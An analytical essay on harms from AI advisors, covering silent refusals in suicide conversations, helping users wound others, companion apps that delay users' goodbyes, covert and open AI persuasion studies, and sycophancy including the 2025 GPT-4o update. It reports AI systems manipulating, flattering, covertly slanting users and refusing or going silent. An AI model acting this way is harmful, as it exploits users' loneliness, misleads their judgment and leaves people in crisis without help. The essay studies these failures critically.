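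The ranking of individual models is less reliable than the general pattern. Longer replies have more chances to satisfy a checklist, and the top model wrote the longest, with a median of 747 words against 320 for the field. Adjusting for length moves it from first place to seventh. The researchers also showed 22 of the models their own failed replies beside replies that met the missing item. For 85% of the weight these models had lost, they could pick out the reply that met the item once they had seen the item, but did not choose it when asked only which message was better to send. Their answers sometimes defended leaving the item out, and clinicians would have to judge whether any of those defenses were sound. The comparisons do not explain why a model left something out of its own reply. Even when the researchers gave a model its own account of what was missing, its new reply met the item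 only 53.2% of the time.

These conversations were short, mostly three user messages, whereas people like Adam Raine may talk to a chatbot for months. In a smaller part of the project, testers held conversations of about 40 exchanges with one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and tried to provoke failures. They recorded at least one violation in 18 of the 20 conversations, most often that the model had gone along with the user to keep the conversation pleasant. Because the testers were looking for failures, this result doesn't show how often ordinary users encounter them, but it is consistent with OpenAI's admission about long conversations.

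### When refusal is the harm

A developer worried about lawsuits might set its model to stop responding whenever suicide comes up. Most safety tests would reward this because they check whether a model refused. Rein and colleagues found that one model returned nothing in 7.5% of conversations, and such tests would have counted each silence as a success. The model returned nothing in about a third of the conversations in which the user was becoming more agitated, but in fewer than 1% of those in which the user was planning suicide.

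*Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often eight models, most of them small, refused when given about 3,200 social media posts that disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A reply counted as a refusal if it declined to engage, only referred the person to someone else or was too generic to count as engagement. The worst model, Phi-4-mini, refused 21 to 28% of the time, depending on the collection of posts, while most of the others almost never did. DistressBench likewise found no general pattern of refusal among larger models. Flat refusal therefore looks like a problem of particular models and filters, and developers can probably fix it.

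Removing refusals is not enough to make replies safe, however. When Goel and colleagues told the models what kind of disclosure they were reading, Llama-3.1-8B's refusals on posts from a suicide support forum fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, but the share of its replies with at least one risky feature rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. Some models recommended support services that were irrelevant or not credible. In experiments on the models' internals, suppressing the mechanism behind refusal also made models engage more without making their replies reliably safer.

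Replies improved with instructions from clinicians on how to acknowledge the disclosure, ask about immediate safety and connect the person with help. With these instructions and the labels together, risky replies to the forum posts fell to between 1.9 and 3.3%. The same team wrote the instructions and adapted the scoring guide, and another language model did the scoring, so part of the improvement may come from the instructions matching the guide. Nobody has shown that the people who wrote such posts would have been better off with these replies. Still, the instructions required no retraining, so a company has less excuse for a model that turns people away.

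Calling such a refusal cruel may stretch the word. Invernizzi follows Douglass in separating cruelty from passive injustice, because failing to respond differs from deliberately inflicting pain. Shklar's example of passive injustice is a cashier who gives a shopper the wrong change and ignores the protest, while a woman in the queue sees it and keeps quiet. A chatbot that goes silent is more like the cashier than the onlooker, because it is already dealing with the person. Shklar applied the idea to citizens of constitutional democracies, and a company is not a citizen, but the comparison explains why "we did nothing" is a poor defence for a company that invited the conversation.

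An advisor should therefore refuse a dangerous request but keep talking with the person who made it. If someone asks for a way to end their life, the advisor should withhold it and talk with them about why they want to die and who could be with them tonight. This is harder when the conversation itself may be doing harm. The Habib complaint faults ChatGPT for not ending the conversation or alerting the emergency services. Ending it could leave a 15-year-old alone when they are most in danger. Alerting someone requires the company to know who and where the user is, and false alarms could send police to the homes of people who only wanted to talk. None of these tests measured whether a model can bring another human into the conversation, which is probably what a person in danger needs most.

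### Helping someone be cruel to another person

The person who suffers may never have used the chatbot. In August 2025, according to police, a Connecticut man killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Fortune (2025) reports that her heirs are suing OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT intensified the son's paranoid delusions and helped direct them at his mother. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her. A judge kept the man's account blocked and ordered OpenAI to hand over his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI says it suspended the account when it first learned of the situation, but the woman's lawyer says the company had refused to act for months.

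The law may treat these cases differently from self-harm cases. The Daily Journal reports that Judge Seeborg, in a related federal suit, noted that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew about, and that the known risks may differ between harm to others and self-harm.

Most cruelty of this kind will never reach a court. A father might ask for a punishment that will shame his son, or a manager for a performance review that will make an employee quit. These cases fit Shklar's definition better than any others in this section, because a stronger person deliberately uses pain to get something from a weaker one. The advisor supplies skill and, by writing the words, can make the act feel more reasonable. Models also tend to endorse what a user has already decided to do, which is a form of flattery. The child or employee cannot correct the user's account or give the reply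 a thumbs-down.

Suppose a woman asks for a message that will make her former partner, Daniel, feel worthless. He let her pay off his debts and then left her for someone else. In earlier chats she mentioned that his father used to call him a failure.

An advisor that simply refuses avoids writing anything cruel, but it leaves her angry and alone, and she can write the message herself in five minutes. She may reasonably feel that the advisor has taken Daniel's side.

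An advisor that complies would probably mention the father, since that is the detail most likely to hurt. Memory makes this worse, because something she once said in sympathy is now used to cause pain. Her request is no defence, because the insults are aimed at Daniel and she cannot consent for him. A user who asks a chatbot to roast them can consent because they are the target.

A better answer would help her say what she has good reason to say, such as "You let me pay your debts while you were planning to leave. I feel used, and I don't want to hear from you again." Daniel may find this more painful than an insult, because it is true and he can't dismiss it as spite. The advisor would leave out the father and tell her why. If removing a hurtful line leaves the message's accusation and demand intact, the line was there only to wound.

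This answer has weaknesses too. The advisor has heard only her side, so it can't know that the accusation is fair. If Daniel used to beat her, she is not the stronger party, and the urgent question is whether contacting him is safe. If she never means to send the message, a furious draft might do her good and hurt nobody, though the advisor can't check that she won't send it. Millions of people could also end up breaking up in the same calm, reasonable voice because one company's staff preferred it, so the advisor should leave her anger in and remove only the cruelty.

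### Whether the rule would forbid painful honesty

An advisor can follow a rule against cruelty and still cause pain. A man who plans to give up his salary to write novels may ask whether his manuscript is good enough, and the honest answer may upset him for weeks. He asked for the judgment and needs it for his decision, and the pain is a side effect of telling him. It would be cruel to add that he had always been a fantasist, because that would hurt him without telling him anything about the manuscript.

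Treating every upsetting reply as cruel would make advisors worse. A developer that penalised such replies would soon have a model that praises bad novels and makes excuses for husbands who behave badly. Warmth is also not a reliable sign that a reply is good for the person. Several models in DistressBench met more than 85% of the items on compassion but fewer than half of those on de-escalation, so a person in danger would have received kind words but little other help.

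Honesty is hardest when the person asking is in crisis. Someone thinking about suicide may ask whether their family would be better off without them. An advisor has no grounds for saying yes, but it needn't invent a comforting lie. It can truthfully explain that people in despair often feel like a burden, which is one of the themes Goel and colleagues used to label suicidal posts. Honesty is more difficult if a suicidal man asks whether a fatal car accident was his fault, and it was. The advisor can deal with his safety first and leave the question of blame until someone is with him. But it should not tell him that he did nothing wrong, because he probably knows better and would then have less reason to believe what it says next.

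## Manipulation: influence that gets around a person's judgment

A kind and truthful reply can still wrong the person who reads it. Suppose Ruth has told her AI advisor that evenings have been lonely since her divorce. At eleven one night she writes that she is going to bed, and the advisor answers, "Before you go, you said the nights were hardest. How is tonight?" Ruth stays for another hour. Suppose also that the advisor produces lines like this because they keep people talking.

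Many people would call this manipulation, but philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, writes that there is still no wide philosophical theory of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists tactics as different as charming someone, exaggerating the advantages of a choice and making someone feel guilty, and it is hard to find one feature they share. This disagreement matters in practice because each account supports a different rule for AI advisors.

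### What makes influence manipulative

| Account | Influence is manipulative if... | Ruth's case | Possible without intent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | it fails to engage the person's ability to deliberate | Unclear, since her loneliness may be a reason to talk | Yes |
| Hidden influence | the person is unaware of it and could not easily notice it | Only if she doesn't know why the line appeared | Disputed |
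| Pressure | it attaches a cost to one of the options | Barely, unless she feels guilty about leaving | Yes |
| Trickery | it aims to make the person think, want or feel something the manipulator considers a mistake | Only if someone thinks she is making a mistake | No |
| Indifference | nobody chose the method in order to show the person reasons | Yes | Yes, in the later version |

The most familiar idea is that manipulators bypass a person's reason instead of offering evidence for the person to weigh. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein holds a version of this view, in which influence is manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection. But plenty of harmless influence, such as a friend's cheerful greeting, involves no reflection, and some manipulators use excellent arguments. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, borrows the example of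 a politician who reasons soundly with voters only because she expects that to win the election, and who would presumably switch to slogans if they worked better.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as covert influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. *SHAPE* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn, 2023), a framework for judging when influence is unethical, separates secrecy about the aim from secrecy about the means. For example, Ruth may know that the app's maker profits from long conversations, but not that the app targets her loneliness to prolong them.

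The main objection to the hidden-influence account is that some manipulation is not hidden. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, repeats a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which a father keeps telling his daughter how frightened her parents will be if she visits New York. His guilt-tripping can be entirely obvious, and she still cancels the visit. The account also oddly implies that a victim who sees through the trick was never manipulated. Klenk worries that governments that accepted this account would educate the public and leave the manipulators alone. By the same logic, a company could post a notice that its app is designed to prolong conversations, without changing the app.

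The pressure account covers the father's guilt trip but not the gentle question to Ruth. The trickery account covers more cases. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls it the most influential account and traces it to Robert Noggle, who says a manipulator tries to make people violate what the manipulator *himself* takes to be the norms of belief, desire or emotion. A man who blames his wife for something he knows was his own fault fits this well. Ruth's case doesn't fit, because perhaps nobody has a view about how lonely she ought to feel.

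Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless, or indifferent, influence. Someone acts manipulatively if they try to get another person to do, think or feel something without regard for whether their method reveals any reasons that person has for it. This covers the father, the politician and Ruth's advisor. Even if Ruth had a good reason to stay and talk, the advisor's line is still manipulative on this view, because the system would have produced it whether or not she had one.

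Klenk accepts that, under this proposal, parents who coax a toddler into a coat without explaining the weather are manipulators too. The word "manipulation" therefore no longer implies wrongdoing, and a separate explanation is needed for when manipulation is wrong. Manipulation by an AI advisor is wrong because an adult who asks for help with a decision is asking for reasons, and an advisor that is indifferent to reasons is not giving the help it appears to give.

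### Whether a system can manipulate without meaning to

If manipulation requires intent, and language models have no intentions, then only people can manipulate. Ruth's advisor would not count as manipulative as long as nobody at the company had decided to exploit lonely users. The trickery account has this result because it depends on what the manipulator believes. Klenk's earlier definition does too, because it requires the manipulator to choose the method on purpose.

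Klenk's later version replaces intention with function. Some websites make a subscription very hard to cancel. That design exists because it locks customers in, whatever any particular designer intended. A video site's algorithm may suggest an extremist clip because such clips keep people watching, without checking whether the viewer has a reason to watch. A user might happen to stay after an advisor mentions loneliness once, but the effect is no accident if the system mentions loneliness *because* users then stay.

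Intent can also be defined so that machines can have it. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues cite a proposal that a system intends a behaviour if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. A model that writes out its reasoning before it replies might qualify. But if manipulation required this kind of intent, two advisors could send Ruth the same sentence for the same commercial purpose, and only the one that planned it would have manipulated her. The functional account is more useful for setting standards, because a tester can examine what a developer trained a system to achieve and how the system behaves without settling whether it has a mind.

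This account may be too broad, which Klenk names as a key challenge. A chatbot trained on people's ratings gives every reply partly because similar replies scored well, so even its correct explanation of a mortgage might count as manipulation. The best response is probably to look at what the score measured. The aim of revealing reasons helps to explain the reply if graders gave high marks to replies that showed users good grounds for a decision, but not if the score was minutes of use. Ordinary approval ratings fall somewhere in between because people reward both sound reasons and agreement, which is why some flattery may be manipulation too.

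### Apps that resist goodbyes

Ruth's case is invented, but it resembles what researchers found in companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with an artificial character. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined six of these apps. A language model played the user, exchanged four messages with the app's character and then said goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app to these farewells and classified them by hand.

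In five of the six apps, an average of 37.4% of replies used an emotional tactic to delay the user's exit, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, Flourish, a mental wellness app run as a public benefit corporation, produced none. The average somewhat overstates the manipulation, because the most common tactic was to complain that the user was leaving too soon, which human friends often do too. Other replies are harder to excuse, such as those in which the character grabbed the user's arm.

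To test whether the tactics work, the researchers then had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The companion replied with either a neutral farewell or a line based on the audit. Participants could leave immediately by pressing a button. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

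| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints at something more to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, while anger explained some of the extra messages after every tactic, as people wrote back to object. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In about three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the person repeated that they were leaving. In over 40% they were polite about it, perhaps because they felt it would be rude to walk away from a program.

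In another experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so it does not seem to need a relationship. The immediate harm is small, since the most effective line kept people for less than a minute and a half. Nobody in these experiments had confided in the companion for a year, as Ruth might have, so the studies can't show what an appeal to real loneliness would do. More worryingly, the last column shows that the hint left people no more inclined to quit than a neutral farewell did, even though it held them longest. "You're leaving already?" made no reliable difference either. Angry customers may deter companies from using the cruder tactics, but they give little protection against these two.

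### How training can produce tactics nobody wrote

De Freitas and colleagues recorded the apps' messages but didn't establish whether anyone at the companies had asked for them. It may be that nobody did, because training for approval or engagement could also produce such messages.

1. The developer picks something to maximise, such as thumbs-up ratings, the length of conversations or the number of people who return the next day.
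2. The model produces many different replies to similar messages. It learned to write from human text, which is full of people who sulk, hint and make each other feel guilty, so a few of its replies to a goodbye do the same.
3. Those replies score higher. With results like the ones above, a measure of messages sent would favour the hint overwhelmingly, and it would count an irritated reply exactly like a happy one.
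4. Training makes the model more likely to produce whatever scored well. What it picks up is a general pattern, such as raising something unfinished when a user is about to go, which it can apply in conversations that no tester ever saw.
5. If the model can also draw on stored facts about the user, the pattern may come to include whichever facts work best. For Ruth, that would be the divorce.
6. The company's staff see that conversations are getting longer. Unless somebody reads the replies to goodbyes, they may take this as a sign that the product has improved.

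An AI advisor can come to exploit loneliness without anyone deciding that it should. Engineers have known about the general problem for years from video and news feeds that maximise viewing time. Unlike those feeds, an advisor writes its own material and can fit it to one person.

Developers can interrupt the process by scoring replies differently. They might penalise replies that delay an exit, or ask users a month later whether they are glad they stayed. Delayed measures like this would discourage the arm-grabbing, because many people said they would quit over it, but might do little about the hint, which people hardly resented. A company that trains only against complaints may therefore end up with tactics its users don't notice.

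Recent tests suggest that models need little encouragement to manipulate people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies by Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. About a third read cards with one-sided information. The rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of moving them towards one answer. For half of these people, the researchers also instructed the model to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. For the other half, they gave it only the goal and an instruction not to deceive anyone or invent facts.

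In the policy conversations, the model used at least one of eight manipulative techniques in 30.3% of its replies when told to, and in 8.8% when given only the goal. The 8.8% figure matters more because nobody had asked for the techniques. It may be a little high, since another model did the counting and could have mistaken an honest argument about a dangerous policy for an appeal to fear. The experiment changed the model's instructions without retraining it, so it shows that a goal can bring out such tactics, but not how far training would strengthen them.

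Using more of these techniques didn't reliably change more minds. On the policy questions, both versions of the model influenced people more than the cards did on most measures, with no significant difference between the two versions. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of belief, while casting doubt on the person's surroundings and disparaging other groups were associated with more. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, and people in India responded differently from people in the other two countries. A regulator who wants to know whether an advisor manipulates people about their marriages will therefore have to test conversations about marriage, which these studies did not include.

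Akbulut and colleagues count an attempt to manipulate as a harm in itself, even if it fails, whereas the European Union's ban on manipulative techniques depends on significant harm. Their approach is more practical for AI advisors, because testers can check what a model writes before release but not what happens to a user's marriage three years later.

### Open persuasion works better than covert persuasion

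The strongest evidence of how AI can affect people's opinions comes from studies of open persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included members of the public, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and could earn a bonus of up to £1,000.

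The AI was more persuasive than every group, moving people 4.6 points further than the debaters did and 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did. Coaching against the AI narrowed the debaters' gap but did not close it. The gap disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of a human's messages. Without those limits, the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. It also made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when restricted.

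The total number of claims predicted how far people moved better than the number of accurate claims did. People could hardly tell which persuaders were telling them falsehoods. In the fourth experiment, the AI and professional fundraisers each asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. People who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more on average than people who had chatted about something else, and those who talked to the fundraisers gave 7 pence more.

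When the researchers returned to the policy questions after a median of ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months. This is somewhat reassuring for political opinions, which people can revise, but someone who resigns from a job within a week of being persuaded can't easily undo that when the effect wears off.

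Whether this was manipulation depends on which account of manipulation is used. Nothing important was hidden and the AI offered information, so people appeared to be exercising their judgment. But Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues count flooding people with irrelevant information as a way of bypassing reason, and a reader who receives 37 claims in 15 minutes cannot check many of them. On Klenk's view, the AI resembles the politician. The researchers gave it an information-heavy strategy because earlier work had found that strategy the most effective.

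Covert persuasion was much weaker. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided the voters into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used the normal chatbot, and one of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

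Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), while the single open conversation shifted it by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 percentage point with covert argument, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and by about 21 points with the open conversation.

One reason is that the chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to influence never saw the subject mentioned, although the researchers had added features to encourage talk about the economy. Even people who received the message moved by only an estimated 0.068 standard deviations. A passing remark, typically about 54 words in a conversation, evidently has much less effect than a sustained argument.

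Users whom the chatbot tried to persuade covertly were slightly more likely to find it biased and to think it was trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they sent about as many messages as everyone else. Users in the open conversation were far more aware that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, but it still changed their minds.

This weakens the case for basing a standard on whether influence is hidden. If awareness protected people, the open conversation should have been less effective. A rule that only required advisors to disclose their aims would not restrict the more powerful form of influence. Openness is still valuable because people can complain about influence they can see or choose another advisor, but it doesn't replace checking the quality of the reasons.

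The result is also less reassuring about personal advice than about politics, because the covert chatbot could try to persuade people only when they mentioned the economy. A woman who asks an advisor whether to leave her husband has already raised the subject, wants a long answer and may come back every night for a month. An advisor with a hidden preference could use the kind of sustained conversation that makes open persuasion effective, and she would have no particular reason to suspect a motive such as its owner's profit.

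Velez and colleagues ran a smaller test that is closer to this situation. During the first four weeks, they paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave either a positively slanted view or a balanced one. The slanted version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. That is about half the effect of the open conversation and five times that of the eight-week covert campaign. The comparison is rough because the topics differ, but it suggests that a covert slant has more effect when people are already discussing the subject.

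In a footnote, Velez and colleagues also report a test using opening messages from the covert group's conversations. They generated replies to these messages under both the covert and the open instructions, then scored the replies with a reward model, a program that predicts which replies people will like. The covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher. If a developer used a score like this to train a model that already had some slant, the training would favour subtle slant over blatant slant, though it would not create the slant by itself.

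### A test, and where it fails

Klenk suggests comparing the method an influencer chose with the method they would have chosen if they had wanted to reveal reasons. An AI advisor manipulates a user if it pushes them towards something by means it would have used whether or not they had a good reason for it. A tester can check for this by changing the user's reasons, keeping everything else the same and seeing whether the push changes too.

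In one version of the conversation, Ruth says she has nothing on tomorrow and would love some company. In another, she has to be at work at six. In a third, her sister is about to phone. An advisor that responds to her reasons will sometimes invite her to stay in the first version and will say goodnight in the other two. If the line about lonely nights appears equally often in all three, her reasons don't explain it. The tester can then keep her situation fixed and vary what the company stands to gain, for instance by comparing what the advisor says about her loneliness when she is leaving with what it says mid-chat. If the advisor brings up loneliness mainly when she tries to leave, that is strong evidence that the line is meant to keep her there.

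The same method works for open argument. Suppose a man asks whether to accept a job abroad. The tester halves the salary, or adds a sick parent at home, and checks whether the advisor's case for going gets weaker. If the advisor still produces thirty arguments for the move, it is trying to persuade him to go regardless of his circumstances, even if all thirty are true.

For goodbyes, developers can skip the experiment and adopt a simple rule. When a user says they are leaving, the advisor should let them go unless there are signs that they are in danger. The wellness app in the audit did this all 200 times. The exception is necessary because the same words, "before you go", could be right for someone who has just hinted at suicide.

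Applying the test requires a judgment about what counts as a good reason, and people will disagree. Some would say that Ruth's loneliness at eleven at night is a good reason to keep talking to whoever is there, while others would say she needs sleep and human company. Testers can avoid part of the problem by using cases in which the user has stated their own priorities, but many people ask for advice because they haven't settled their priorities.

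Defining manipulation as influence that gets around a person's judgment also wrongly includes some pressure that people want. For example, a man might ask his advisor to nag him about the gym until he goes, whatever excuses he makes. The sensible exception is for pressure that the user requested and can switch off, although a company could abuse it by burying the request in a sign-up form.

Outsiders will find the test hard to run. They can invent users and compare the replies, and Velez and colleagues point out that an audit could find covert persuasion because it has to appear somewhere in what a chatbot writes. But an advisor that remembers a year of Ruth's conversations may treat her quite differently from an invented user with no history. A small slant would show up only over thousands of conversations, which only the company can see.

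The most serious failure involves influence that has already changed what the user wants. Suppose Ruth's advisor has kept her talking every night for a year, and she has stopped phoning her sister. She now wants to talk at eleven and says so when asked. A tester who looks at one night's conversation will see an advisor responding to a user who has a good reason to stay. To detect the manipulation, the tester would have to know what Ruth wanted before she installed the app.

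## Flattery: advisors that take the user's side

An advisor can mislead people without changing what they want, just by agreeing with what they already think. Suppose a man writes that he was right to stop speaking to an old friend, and the advisor replies with three warm paragraphs about boundaries. He feels better but knows no more about whether he was right. Researchers call this sycophancy. Few developers intend to build sycophantic systems, and one company has explained in some detail how it did so by accident.

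### How approval teaches a model to agree

Models learn to produce replies that score well. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's scores combine several reward signals, each with its own weight. These signals may include whether a reply is correct and whether users like it.

A model can learn to flatter without anyone wanting it to. In an example with invented numbers, a woman asks whether she was wrong to read her husband's messages. A candid reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 for quality and 0.8 for approval. If approval counts for a fifth of the total score, the candid reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.64. If approval counts for half, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65.

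On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI thought that this and other changes that had each looked good alone had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. ChatGPT's memory also made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it does so generally.

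Before the release, the update had done well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it had liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery, even though its own Model Spec discouraged it. The company gave more weight to the users' response and released the update. It had therefore relied on approval both to train the model and to decide whether to release it, so the release decision could miss the same flattery that training had missed.

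By Sunday the 27th, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier model on Monday, which took about a day. Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The same document attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. Outsiders can't rerun the training to check this explanation, but it fits Sharma's finding that users gave riskier conversations more thumbs-up ratings than average.

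### How often models side with the user

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured flattery in 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and four other developers. Its measure was the share of replies that explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, among replies that took an explicit position for or against it.

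They began with 3,027 requests for everyday advice. The human replies, from popular Reddit comments and professional columnists, endorsed the person's action 39% of the time. The paper's abstract says that AI models did so "49% more often" and the main text gives 48%, but these figures are percentage points. An earlier version with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lists rates of 77 to 94% for the individual models. The average is about 87%, which is 48 points above the human rate and more than twice as high. The Decoder also reads the published chart in percentage points.

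All these rates leave out the majority of replies, which took no explicit position. In the earlier version's data, the models endorsed the user's action in about 25% of all replies, and people did in about 12%. Much of the models' flattery consists of not telling users that they are wrong. The models explicitly disapproved in 3% of their replies and people in 19%, a larger gap than for endorsement.

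The next test used r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which readers had blamed the writer. One writer had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch in a park without bins. A reader replied that visitors should take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable". On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of these cases. The human figure is 0% because the researchers chose only posts where the vote went against the writer. An ordinary reader would sometimes disagree with the vote, so the comparison exaggerates the gap between a model and an ordinary reader.

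Cheng and colleagues also gave the models 6,560 statements about potentially harmful conduct, such as a plan to copy a former supervisor's signature onto some work and submit it. Among replies that took a position, the models endorsed the conduct 47% of the time on average, from 22% for Qwen to 71% for DeepSeek. The researchers had no human replies to compare these with.

The researchers ran these tests in 2025 on models that companies have since replaced. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent standard opening messages to 102 models, including some that were current in September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and this imbalance showed no significant trend after 2024.

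### What flattery did to people in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a Reddit quarrel and read a reply that either took their side or criticised them. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a flattering or critical chatbot for eight rounds. Everyone rated, on a seven-point scale, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise make amends. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after flattery than after criticism.

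| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, reply in a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants who imagined a quarrel also wrote a message to the other person. After criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after flattery. Neither the tone of a reply nor its label changed its effect on people's judgments, though they trusted it less when they believed an AI had written it. Participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher for quality and trusted their source more.

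Few people seem to have noticed the flattery. According to Stanford University (2026), where most of the researchers worked, participants found the flattering and critical chatbots equally objective. One reason may be that models rarely say outright that the user is right. When a user asked about having deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed, the model used neutral, academic language, calling the behavior "unconventional".

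The experiments had no neutral chatbot, and in the live chat the researchers instructed the critical version to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The gap could therefore come from flattery making people more stubborn, criticism making them more contrite, or both. Cheng and colleagues say they left out neutral replies because people often took them as approval. That is a fair reason, but a group that talked to no chatbot would have avoided the problem. For the live chat, the researchers also looked for quarrels in which either side might reasonably be right, so nobody knows how many of these participants ought to have apologised.

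### When a flattering advisor still changes minds

Conlon and Schwardmann did include a comparison without a chatbot. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger or how to divide savings between a safe account and a fund. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For some decisions they then chose straight away, and for others they spent about three minutes with a chatbot before choosing. The chatbot's instructions imitated ChatGPT's style, and a second version had extra instructions to help people feel confident in their leaning.

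The ordinary chatbot flattered people, with 62% of the considerations it raised, on average, supporting the user's leaning. Yet the chat brought people who had leaned in opposite directions closer together. Without a chat, their choices were about 1.03 standard deviations apart, and the chat reduced this gap by 0.22, or roughly a fifth. With the more flattering version, 77% of the considerations supported the user's leaning, and the gap was about the same as with no chat. But 82% of the 249 experts Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed predicted that a flattering chatbot would push people further apart.

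The ordinary chat helped on questions with a correct answer, where people made smaller errors afterward. But when two people disagree about how much to give a stranger, each may be right by their own values, and nothing shows that moving their answers closer together is an improvement. The paper's conclusion that AI advice "tends to improve rather than harm judgment" goes further than this evidence.

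The two papers contradict each other less than they seem to. In both, more flattery kept people closer to their original position. But Cheng and colleagues compared a flatterer with a critic, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a mild flatterer with no advisor. Someone with a mildly flattering advisor can end up better informed than with no advisor, but still worse informed than with a candid one.

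The subject of the advice matters too. A chatbot advising on an investment can include facts the user doesn't have among its compliments, but in a quarrel it has only the user's account. The user most needs the other person's view, but Cheng and colleagues found that their flattering chatbot brought this up in fewer than 10% of its replies. Conlon and Schwardmann's data are consistent with this, since people's choices converged more in conversations where the chatbot stated more facts. The balance of arguments also predicted the effect better than compliments did. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy similarly distinguishes "numerical" sycophancy, which moves an answer towards what the user believes, from "verbal" sycophancy, which is flattering language.

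Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may do more damage where people's identities are at stake. Repeating the live-chat experiment on real quarrels, with a control group that talks to nobody, could test this. Until then, Conlon and Schwardmann's results are the better guide to advice about money, and Cheng and colleagues' results are the better guide to advice about friends and partners.

### Why seeing through flattery is not enough

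Conlon and Schwardmann explain their result with a simple model. The advisor has an honest estimate *s* and sends the message *m = s + βd*, where *β* is the amount of flattery and *d* is +1 or −1, depending on which way the user leans. A user who expects flattery subtracts the expected amount from the message, then moves their view part of the way towards the remainder.

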